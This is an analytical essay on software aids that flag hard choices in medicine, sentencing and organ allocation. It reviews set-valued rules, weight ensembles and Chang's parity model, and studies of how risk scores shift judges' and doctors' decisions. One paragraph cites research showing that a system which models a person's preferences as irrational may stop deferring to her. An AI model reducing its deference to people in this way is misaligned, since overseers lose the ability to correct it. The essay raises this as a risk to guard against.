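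Whether a defendant can reasonably be asked to accept a sentence set by a rule depends partly on how the rule classifies his case. A rule can treat all cases in the same category alike and still be unjust because of how it draws the categories. The federal sentencing guidelines, for example, treated everyone caught with the same drug consistently, but they set much longer sentences for crack cocaine than for powder, and those longer sentences fell mainly on Black defendants.

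The rule could also be a presumption rather than a number. A legislature could presume a community order for addicted people who burgle empty houses, provided that a treatment place is available. This would settle the burglar's case but leave open how much recovery is worth against punishment for arson or fraud, which an exact weight in a sentencing program would fix. Parliament's 2026 presumption in favour of suspending short prison terms likewise decides a class of cases and leaves judges to identify the exceptional ones.

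Software could help a legislature find the classes of cases that need a rule. For the 100 earlier burglars, it could show that 60 went to prison and 40 did not, and list the judges' reasons, without turning the split into a proposed sentence. If the legislature found no difference between the two groups in those reasons, it would know that these burglars' sentences had depended on which judge they got.

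## How to build an aid that reports a hard choice

Some software lists judges' reasons without proposing a sentence. Engineers and philosophers have designed other aids that can also stop before giving a verdict. These designs differ in the input they require from people and in their output.

| Design | What people put in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off display | The outcomes that matter, with an estimate of each for every option | Every option that no other option beats |
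| Set-valued rule | The smallest difference in each outcome that matters | One treatment, or several |
| Unanimity ensemble | A range of acceptable weights | A ranking if all the weights agree, otherwise a warning |
| Parity model | Judgements of value, for one kind of choice | A ranking, or a request for a person to decide |

### Trade-off displays

Wang gives the example of a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but long journeys cost money and can damage the liver. The researchers used historical US records to simulate the national transplant system under hundreds of versions of seven distribution schemes. One version ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. For each version, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between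 regions, distance travelled and how sick the recipients were. They plotted the results as curves showing the versions that no other version beats, and left the choice among these to policymakers.

Each rule on such a curve still produces a complete ranking when a liver arrives. Officials make the hard choice once, when they choose the rule, so surgeons with only hours to act don't have to make it.

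The official who picks a rule makes a trade. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes users who inspect the remaining policies and choose one informally, implicitly trading the objectives against each other. The curve makes that trade easy to state. If the next rule along would save ten more lives a year but add 50 miles to the average journey, an official who rejects it has decided that saving ten lives a year doesn't justify the extra miles.

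Designers also have to decide what rules an option out. The survey keeps a policy only if it comes first under at least one setting of the weights. When the formula is a weighted sum, this test is stricter than Pareto-optimality. The compromise treatment that rated 0.7 for survival and 0.5 for speech is Pareto-optimal, but no setting of the weights gives it the highest total, so a display that used the survey's test would hide it from the woman with the larynx tumour.

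### Sets of treatments

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, wanted a rule that could narrow the options without asking anyone for an exchange rate. Their rule needs one threshold for each outcome: the smallest difference that would lead a doctor to change a patient's treatment if everything else stayed the same. With two treatments and two outcomes, it works like this:

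1. Estimate from trial data how much better or worse one treatment would be than the other for this patient, on each outcome.
2. If a treatment is better by at least the threshold on one outcome, and not worse by as much as the threshold on the other, recommend it alone.
3. Otherwise return both.

Laber and colleagues tried the rule on CATIE, a large American trial of drugs for schizophrenia. One part of the trial covered 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. They compared olanzapine with three alternatives on symptoms and body mass index, with a threshold of five percentile points for each. Under their model, olanzapine would be about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index for a patient with median scores. The rule returned both options for every patient.

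The rule was more decisive for 56 patients whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms. Clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms than the alternatives, and its predicted effect on weight was small for most patients, so the rule recommended clozapine alone. It returned both options only for roughly the leanest quarter, for whom clozapine's predicted disadvantage on weight passed the threshold. But neither outcome measured clozapine's other serious side effects or the close monitoring it requires, and a patient who saw "clozapine" as the only recommendation might not realise that these had been left out.

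The thresholds also contain value judgements. If Laber and colleagues had set both at seven points instead of five, olanzapine's 6.5-point advantage on symptoms for the median patient in the larger group would no longer count as meaningful, but its 8-point disadvantage on weight still would. The rule would then recommend only the alternatives. The rule also treats its estimates as exact, although the standard error implies that olanzapine's advantage on symptoms could be anything from about zero to 13 points.

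A rule may return a set of two treatments because they are nearly equal or because each is much better in one respect. In the schizophrenia trial, Laber and colleagues' rule returned both for the second reason. They also applied it to a trial for chronic depression that compared a drug alone with the drug plus therapy. For some of those patients it returned both because adding therapy seemed to make little difference to either depression or physical functioning. If the screen shows only the names of the treatments, a doctor can't tell which reason applies. The screen could easily show the differences between the treatments too, because the rule has already calculated them.

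Even a conflict may not be a hard choice. If a slightly hoarse voice passes the threshold for speech, the rule will return both thirty years of life with a hoarse voice and two months with a perfect one, because under the rule no number of extra years can make up for that loss.

Laber and colleagues simulated patients who wanted different things from treatment. They compared sets of treatments, from which a doctor would choose, with a single score that used one weight for everybody. When many patients faced treatments with opposite effects, a slightly wrong weight could do almost as much harm as a doctor who always picked the worst treatment in the set. A doctor who picked the best one three times out of four did fairly well in all the simulations. But the researchers assumed that success rate, and they gave every patient an exact weight. The result is a good argument against using one weight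 for patients who differ, but it doesn't cover patients who have no exact weight.

Sets are harder to calculate when treatment has several stages, because the best first drug may depend on what the doctor prescribes later, which a later set leaves open. Laber and colleagues therefore keep a first drug if it would be a reasonable choice under at least one later policy that stays within the sets. In the schizophrenia data, they had to consider 61,659 later policies. For their example patient, some of these policies favoured only the newer drugs and others left both options open, so the rule returned both. This protects a patient's freedom to choose, but because a single policy is enough to keep a drug, the sets may rule out very little at the first stage.

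*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) returns to a weighted sum. It estimates each patient's own weights, lets them change from one stage of treatment to the next, and recommends the treatment expected to satisfy the patient most. This improves on using the same weights for everyone when patients know which trade-offs they would accept. But a woman who finds neither treatment better would still get one recommendation, based on a weight she never had.

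### Sets that reflect weak evidence

Other tools return several treatments because the evidence doesn't show which is best. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that calculates a range for each treatment's expected outcome. It finds the highest lower end among these ranges, then keeps every treatment whose range has an upper end at least that high.

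Suppose the estimates of five-year survival run from 46 to 62% after surgery and from 33 to 49% after radiotherapy. The tool returns both treatments because radiotherapy's upper estimate of 49% is above surgery's lower estimate of 46%. A larger study then narrows the ranges to 51 to 57% and 38 to 44%, which no longer overlap, so the tool recommends surgery alone. The tool had offered the woman radiotherapy, which would save her voice, only because researchers knew too little about it.

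Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues argue that a set of treatments gives doctors room to consider costs, side effects and what the patient prefers. It does, but a set that results from weak evidence gives them that room only until the evidence improves. An approver can find out whether a tool's sets result from weak evidence or from a conflict between values by asking the firm whether they would shrink to one treatment if the data were perfect. Sets that result from a conflict between values would not.

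A set is also harder to evaluate than a single recommendation, because the result depends on what the doctor picks from it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest two estimates. One assumes that doctors pick at random from the set, which gives a lower limit if doctors do better than chance. The other assumes that they prescribe as they have in the past. A hospital could use both estimates, but both measure only one outcome. If that outcome is survival, the tool will score worse when a doctor helps a patient keep her voice by choosing a treatment with a lower chance of survival.

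*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for finding treatments that are nearly equivalent on one measure, such as survival, so that doctors and patients can choose among them by side effects or preference. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) similarly looks for the largest set of nearly optimal actions to offer a doctor. If the measure is survival, these designs let other considerations matter only when treatments have nearly equal survival rates. A gap of 13 percentage points is too large for that, so the aid would probably show the woman only surgery.

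### Many weightings at once

Wang proposes a design that can distinguish hard choices from easy ones even when each option is better in some respect. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a different permissible ranking. The aid needs ratings for each option and a set of weightings, each an acceptable way to balance the objectives. It ranks the options separately under each weighting. If the same option comes first under every weighting, the aid recommends it. If the options are equal under every weighting, it reports a tie. If the top option differs between weightings, it reports a hard choice.

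In the larynx case, surgery rates 0.8 for survival and 0.3 for speech, and radiotherapy rates 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose any weight on survival from 0.6 to 0.9 is acceptable.

| Weight on survival | Surgery | Surgery with survival raised to 0.82 | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.720 |
| 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.630 |

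Radiotherapy ranks above surgery at weights of 0.6 and 0.7 but below it at 0.8 and 0.9, so the aid reports a hard choice. The improved operation ranks above the original one at all four weights, but above radiotherapy at only some of them. The woman makes these same judgements in the small-improvement test, and no single weight could reproduce them.

The same range handles an easy choice correctly. Thirty years with a hoarse voice might be rated 1.0 for survival and 0.8 for speech, and two months with a perfect voice 0.05 for survival and 1.0 for speech. With a weight of 0.6 on survival, the totals are 0.92 and 0.43. With a weight of 0.9, they are 0.98 and about 0.15. The longer life scores higher at every weight in the range.

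Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model, and he doesn't test whether it would work in practice. For weighted sums, an ensemble adds very little computation. The gap between two options' totals changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so an option with the higher total at weights of both 0.6 and 0.9 also has the higher total at every weight between them. The aid therefore needs only two calculations for each pair of options or, with more objectives, one for each corner of the region of acceptable weights. An ensemble of large models that engineers had to train could require much more computation.

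Ties are harder to handle. Two different weights can both make a pair of options equal only if the options have identical ratings, so the shopper who likes her two bundles of fruit equally would get a report of a hard choice. The designers could avoid this by giving her a single weighting, but only if they already knew she was indifferent. The ensemble can represent the difference between a tie and a hard choice, but people have to supply the information that distinguishes them.

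Engineers already use ranges of weights in robust optimisation, which looks for a decision that holds up when the correct weight is uncertain. Wang says his ensemble is different because there is no correct weight. The calculations may look the same, so whoever reads the output needs to know which kind of range was used. If the weights differ because the hospital is unsure what the patient wants, someone should ask her. If she has thought about it and accepts the whole range, more questions won't produce a single weight.

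### Where the range comes from

Nothing about the tumour determines that the range should run from 0.6 to 0.9, and a different range can change the result:

- From 0.76 to 0.9, every weight favours surgery, and the woman never learns that the choice might be hard.
- From 0.74 to 0.9, the weights disagree at first, but they all favour surgery once its survival rating rises to 0.82.
- From 0 to 1, the aid reports a hard choice whenever each option is better on one objective, including the choice between thirty years and two months.

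With the widest range, the ensemble gives the same result as Pareto optimisation for any two options. If the range shrinks to one number, the ensemble becomes an ordinary weighted sum. Whoever sets the range therefore controls how often the aid reports a hard choice, and a firm that wants a decisive product has a reason to keep the range narrow.

The woman can supply her range of weights without naming any numbers. Her doctor describes better and better operations until she says surgery is clearly the better treatment, then worse and worse ones until she says radiotherapy is. If surgery's survival rating is *s*, its total is *sw* + 0.3(1 − *w*) and radiotherapy's is still 0.9 − 0.3*w*. The totals are equal when *w* = 0.6/*s*. If she prefers surgery once *s* reaches 0.9 and radiotherapy once it falls to 0.7, her weights run from about 0.67 to 0.86. At the actual rating of 0.8, the tipping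 point is 0.75, which is inside that range, so her choice is hard.

Her answers give the range exact ends, although her judgement may not be that exact. The aid would report a hard choice for an operation rated 0.89 and recommend surgery for one rated 0.91, even though she may see no important difference between them. If hard choices come from vagueness, as John Broome thinks, any exact boundary will misrepresent some cases near it. The aid can reduce this problem by showing the tipping point as well as the verdict. A woman who reads that radiotherapy ranks first below 0.75 and surgery above it, and that her own answers run from 0.67 to 0.86, can see how close the case is.

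A range for sentencing or organ allocation can't come from one person. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) proposes that the people a system affects take part while engineers design, train and deploy it, with a formal way to dissent at each stage. The paper discusses Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photos, a disproportionate 40% of the false matches were people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a serious purpose.

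Part of that dispute was about who decides which setting is safe. Someone also has to decide where a range of weights begins and ends, and offenders and householders should be able to object that the range is too narrow or leaves out their view. Their objections are more useful before a court starts using the aid. The people consulted may still disagree, and a range that includes every weight anyone proposed may be so wide that the aid reports a hard choice in nearly every case.

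### Chang's parity model

Chang wants designers to build hard choices into the machine from the start. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang proposed two changes to how machines evaluate options.

The first is to feed in values instead of proxies. A hiring tool might use resemblance to current employees' CVs as a proxy for being good at the job. It would then mark down good applicants whose CVs look different. Chang argues that no such proxy can track a value across a wide range of circumstances. In the larynx case, the percentage of words that strangers understand is a proxy for the value, which is how good it is for this woman to be able to talk in that way.

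Chang is right that proxies fail in this way, but replacing them leaves much of the work to whoever supplies the values. Someone has to judge how good a particular kind of speech is for a particular patient, and two doctors may judge differently. An approver would need to know who made these judgements and whether those people would judge the same way a month later.

Chang also proposes building small systems, each for one kind of normative problem. A hospital would have one aid for choices about a single patient and another for sharing scarce organs, even if both dealt with the same disease. This would help with the language models that gave different priorities depending on whether a prompt mentioned a medical team or a committee. It would also limit the damage from a badly chosen range, because a range that suits one kind of choice wouldn't carry over to another.

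Chang's rule is that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input", but she would not apply it to every unclear case. In her chapter, she argues that how options compare rules out choosing at random when they are on a par, but not when they are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely ranked. A machine that followed her theory exactly would therefore have to tell parity from incomparability. The small-improvement test can't do this, because it gives the same results for both, and neither can Wang's ensemble. A hospital can avoid the problem by referring both kinds of case to the patient, since in neither should a doctor choose the treatment for a patient's larynx at random.

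Wang objects that Chang never specifies which sort of AI she has in mind. This objection is serious, because an engineer can't build the model from the philosophy alone. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to define hard choices by the reasons a chooser has, because current machines don't respond to reasons. That objection matters less for an aid that only has to detect a pattern and alert a person.

Chang and the robotics researcher Nick Hawes now lead a project to turn it into software. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project has a one-year grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, and uses simplified "toy" models. The team includes engineers and the logician Kit Fine. In the strand on recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most in that case. The team is also developing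 a prototype app in which a language model helps people with personal choices. It would identify whether a choice is hard, go through the values at stake and ask what the user is willing to commit to.

The undated Oxford page sets out these aims but gives no test results. The app would also depend on a language model's ability to recognise a hard choice, and the experiments so far give little reason to trust that ability. In a February 2026 interview, reported in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, Chang still described the change as one that developers need to make, and said it would be expensive. A hospital could build a small ensemble for two treatments in a spreadsheet today, but it would have to wait for the parity model.

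### After the aid reports a hard choice

In Chang's recruitment system, the committee's answer also shapes how the algorithm works from then on. That could quickly stop the system from reporting hard choices. Suppose the larynx aid accepts weights from 0.6 to 0.9, and the woman chooses radiotherapy. If her choice lowers the aid's upper limit to 0.75, the next patient with the same ratings gets a recommendation for radiotherapy and no sign that the choice was hard. A hiring committee might want its past commitments to bind it, because it remains the same committee, but a hospital should reset the range for every patient.

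Learning from many patients causes a different problem if the system assumes that every pair of options can be ranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that such a system will model a person choosing between incomparable options as less than fully rational, because she may choose differently on different occasions. Earlier work that the paper builds on found that a machine has less reason to defer to someone if it has little uncertainty about her preferences and models her as irrational. An aid could therefore stop consulting people in the cases where it most needs to. The paper proposes dropping the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that every pair has a ranking, so that the system can treat "neither is better" as an answer instead of a mistake.

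An aid can also refer too many decisions to people, which Wang points out can defeat the purpose of automating them. Even in a hospital, doctors can't use a warning that appears for every patient to identify who needs a longer conversation. In the CATIE example, the rule returned both options for all 295 patients. It could still show each patient what they would gain and lose, but it couldn't pick out those whose choice was unusually difficult. Before approving an aid, a hospital can run it on last year's cases and count the warnings. If there are too many, narrowing the range will reduce them, but the aid will then settle some of those choices for the patients.

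An aid can report every hard choice correctly and still not prevent a bad sequence of choices. The woman who gave up a place with the better surgeon for radiotherapy, and then switched back to surgery when only the ordinary surgeon was free, would have seen a correct report both times. The aid could keep a list of the options she has turned down and warn her before she accepts one that is worse than something on the list under every weighting. It shouldn't block the choice, since she may have changed her mind for a good reason. The list wouldn't help two transplant centres whose separate choices together waste a year of life, because no single person made both choices.

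### Looking for a better option

Before anyone settles a hard choice, it is worth checking whether the options are described too broadly. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The paper applies the same idea to one person with two values. This person divides a broad option into more specific versions and looks for one that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on at least one. If she finds one, she can choose it without weighing the values against each other.

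The paper proves that such a search has some chance of success, provided that the person is uncertain enough for a winning version to be possible. This guarantee is weak, because the chance could be one in a thousand. The paper also assumes that the person's current rating of a broad option equals the average rating she expects across its specific versions. Surgery rates 0.3 for speech, so versions that match radiotherapy's 0.9 can make up at most a third of the possibilities, and a winning version must also avoid losing too much survival. A surgeon may know at once that no such version exists for this tumour.

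An aid could still help with the search by listing variants of each treatment that the doctor hasn't mentioned, such as a different way of restoring speech after surgery. Most would improve one rating a little and leave the choice hard. According to the paper, the woman should keep looking only while the expected benefit of another round is at least as large as its downsides, which include giving the tumour more time to grow.

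## What happens when people decide with a score in front of them

Telling a doctor that a choice is hard is of little use if the doctor then takes whichever option the screen shows first. Even an aid that only advises can change a person's decision in two ways.

Suppose the judge in the burglar's case thinks there is a 40% chance that he will reoffend, and would imprison him if the chance were above 50%. The risk assessment tool estimates 55%. If she defers to the tool's prediction, she sends him to prison because her estimate of the risk has changed. Now suppose the tool's estimate is also 40%, but seeing a risk score makes her think more about the next burglary and less about his recovery, and she becomes willing to imprison anyone above 35%. She still sends him to prison, but this time because she is weighing her values differently.

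Deferring to the tool improves a judge's decisions if the tool is more accurate than she is, and data on reoffending can show whether it is. The same data can't show how high the risk should be before she chooses prison, which is why it matters for hard choices if a score shifts how she balances competing values. Suppose 100 judges each find that neither of two sentences is better for the same burglar, and 50 of them choose prison without a score but 60 do with one. None of the extra ten has made a mistake, so no test of accuracy would detect that the score changed the outcome in ten cases.

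### An experiment that separates the two effects

Researchers can't tell from a sentence alone why a judge chose prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) designed an experiment to investigate the reasons behind such decisions. They recruited 2,140 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half considered whether to release or jail defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk.

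Green and Chen also needed to know how risky the participants thought each defendant was. Asking the people who made the decisions would have prompted all of them to think about risk, even those who saw no score. So a quarter of the participants only estimated risk, and the rest only made decisions. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. For decisions made with the score, they averaged only the estimates made with it, and likewise for decisions made without it.

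In the pretrial setting, the score made people's risk estimates slightly more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 40.6% to 38.9%. It also changed how likely people were to detain a defendant at a given level of estimated risk. Each extra ten percentage points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score made detention 6.3 percentage points less likely for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, but 8.7 points more likely for one at 60%. According to Green and Chen's fitted equations, the effect switched from reducing detention to increasing it at an estimated risk of about 42%.

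When people saw the score, their average estimate of the risk that a loan applicant would default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, but their rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that chance could explain. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

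Participants who had seen a score became more attentive to risk but didn't seem to notice the change. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

The loan result has another possible explanation. Green and Chen paid the estimators a bonus for accuracy but paid the deciders a flat fee, so the estimators had more reason to adopt the score. If the deciders mostly ignored it, they would have kept rejecting applicants at the old rate while the estimates fell, which would have looked like extra caution in the analysis. They probably didn't ignore it completely, because the accuracy of their decisions fell from 72.2% to 70.5%. The pretrial result has a different weakness. People's estimates probably varied more without a score, so the average would be a less accurate measure of what each decider believed, and the measured link between risk and detention would be weaker. Green and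 Chen report that their data rule out other explanations, such as the score only making people more confident in their estimates.

Even if the shift is real, it isn't necessarily for the worse. In the pretrial simulations, it lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 points to 7.5. Nobody in the experiment chose that result, which a legislature might accept or reject.

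### New advice, same prediction

Evidence from real judges comes from Kentucky, which has used a points system since 1976 to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime before trial. By early 2011, judges saw whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about any defendant. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), judges had released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail in the months before the law.

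Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 50%. The law also told judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases, and this may explain part of the increase. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised such decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could easily see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk.

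Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's risk of being blamed for lenient decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public sees the mistake and may blame the judge, whereas nobody can know that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After the law, the legislature could share the blame for a release. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, similarly suggests that these tools may lend legitimacy to officials who make highly consequential decisions.

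So Kentucky's judges may have valued liberty as much as before and worried less about their careers. The recommendation still changed their choices without changing the estimated risk. In this case, an elected legislature had authority over bail and wanted to reduce the cost of the state's jails. A software firm that printed the same recommendation under its risk scores might influence judges just as much without that authority.

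### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines the scores with the county's own policies and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. Commissioners, the court officials who set bail, saw the scores, flag and recommendation in a random half of hearings and none of them in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) set out a method for analysing the trial.

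Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

| Decision compared with the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

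Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about three-quarters of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they didn't. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, though a county that looked only at the first figure might conclude that the tool decides three cases in four. Even specialists can confuse the two figures. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), gives 70% as the share of cases in which judges who saw the recommendation followed it, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table that is the figure for those who didn't see it. Virginia reports 81.4% compliance with its sentencing guidelines, but there is no comparable figure for judges who hadn't seen them.

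Commissioners required cash bail in roughly 25% of cases in both halves of the trial, but they required it from different kinds of defendants. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when the commissioner couldn't (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, final report).

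The changes in bail had no measurable effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28% of defendants were involved in a new crime when commissioners saw the score, and 27% when they didn't. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the tool was poor at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, and that bail deterred only about 5% of defendants from misbehaving. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to commissioners, partly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have misbehaved.

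Because the trial was randomised, the tool must have caused the change in decisions. Part of the effect may have come through the lawyers, since prosecutors and defenders also saw the scores and could use them in argument. Nobody recorded the commissioners' own estimates of risk, so we can't tell from the trial whether they revised those estimates or gave risk more weight. We can't tell from the crime figures either, because if bail deters so few people, commissioners could give risk much more weight without any visible effect on crime.

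Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Few of the studies they reviewed could measure how decision-makers balanced values, so the findings are less reassuring on that point. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

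### Judges passing sentence

Results from bail hearings can't simply be applied to sentencing. A court deciding on bail has to weigh the risk that a defendant will flee or commit a crime against the liberty of someone it hasn't convicted, and it has no punishment to impose. At sentencing, judges also consider what the offender deserves and his chances of reform. A risk score can lead them to give less weight to these purposes, though the purposes also give them more reasons to resist the score.

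Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the sentencing tools that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s. They compared nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cutoff for a recommended alternative sentence with those who scored just above it, whose risk was almost the same. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The small difference in risk does not easily explain these gaps, unless judges took the recommendation itself as evidence about risk.

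Judges also often ignored the tool. Fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative got one. Imprisonment for nonviolent offences did not change overall, but it fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges departed from the recommendations largely because they were more lenient with young offenders. Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. The burglar's addiction likewise raises the score but reduces blame. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the imprisonment rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges' discretion kept the rise to 4 points, but the tool still made sentences depend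 more on risk and less on blame.

Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of leniency for poor prediction. A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may know that the defendant is likely to reoffend. In the version of their study published in 2024, they describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and add that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

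Judges' discretion also allowed prejudice to affect sentences. Racial disparities didn't measurably change across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. One reason was that judges there treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

The state's separate tool for sex offenders had nearly the opposite effect from what officials intended. It authorised only longer sentences, for people with high scores, but sentences for sex offences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, which fits Albright's account of Kentucky.

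A risk assessment may affect judges' sentences differently depending on the defendant's wealth. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 American judges to sentence an invented defendant. They varied whether he was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Perhaps judges had regarded poverty as a reason for leniency until the assessment led them to see it as a sign of danger. That would be a change in how they weighed competing values, but Green and Chen point out that this design can't distinguish it from a change in how risky they thought the defendant was.

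Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which officials had miscalculated some of the sentences recommended under guidelines. The judges' sentences moved in the same direction as the errors, even though the errors reflected nothing about the crime or the offender. This is evidence that the recommendation itself influences judges, although the errors also misinformed them about what the guidelines required.

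### Doctors who see wrong advice

Research on doctors has concentrated on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

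| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were therefore wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. This is evidence against the assumption that a qualified person will catch a machine's errors. The figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because real systems may make fewer mistakes and radiologists may be more careful when a patient's health depends on the rating. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong advice than with none. It also notes that explaining the advice doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

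Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found that help from GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. That paper tested a system that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions during them, and found some sign of over-reliance.

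*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell those patients' medical notes from the others. It did hardly better than chance, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that doctors would resist bad advice, because the trial wasn't designed to give them any.

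All of these studies use tasks with better and worse answers, such as rating a mammogram or making a diagnosis, so they measure deference. If a doctor sees surgery ranked first and recommends it to the woman with the larynx tumour, that would not count as an error in any of these studies, even if the ranking made the doctor forget about her voice.

### Checking whether a person really decides

Someone deciding whether to approve an aid can test whether it shifts the balance between values by adapting the comparison that Albright made in Kentucky. Every doctor in the test reads the larynx patient's survival figures and what each treatment would do to her speech. A random half of the doctors also see the aid's screen, with surgery ranked first. If more doctors in that half recommend surgery, the difference can't come from new information about survival or speech, because both halves read the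 same facts. A court can run the same test by giving every judge the burglar's 40% risk in a written report and showing a random half of them the score as well.

Comparing live decisions with and without the aid, as Dane County did, is more realistic than using written cases, but it takes many more decisions. With 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure the change in agreement with a standard error of 2 percentage points. With 50 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 9 points, too large to distinguish a change of the size seen in Dane County from chance. A small hospital would learn more by giving the same written cases to many doctors. It could also include some wrong predictions, as Dratsch and colleagues did, which nobody should do with live patients.

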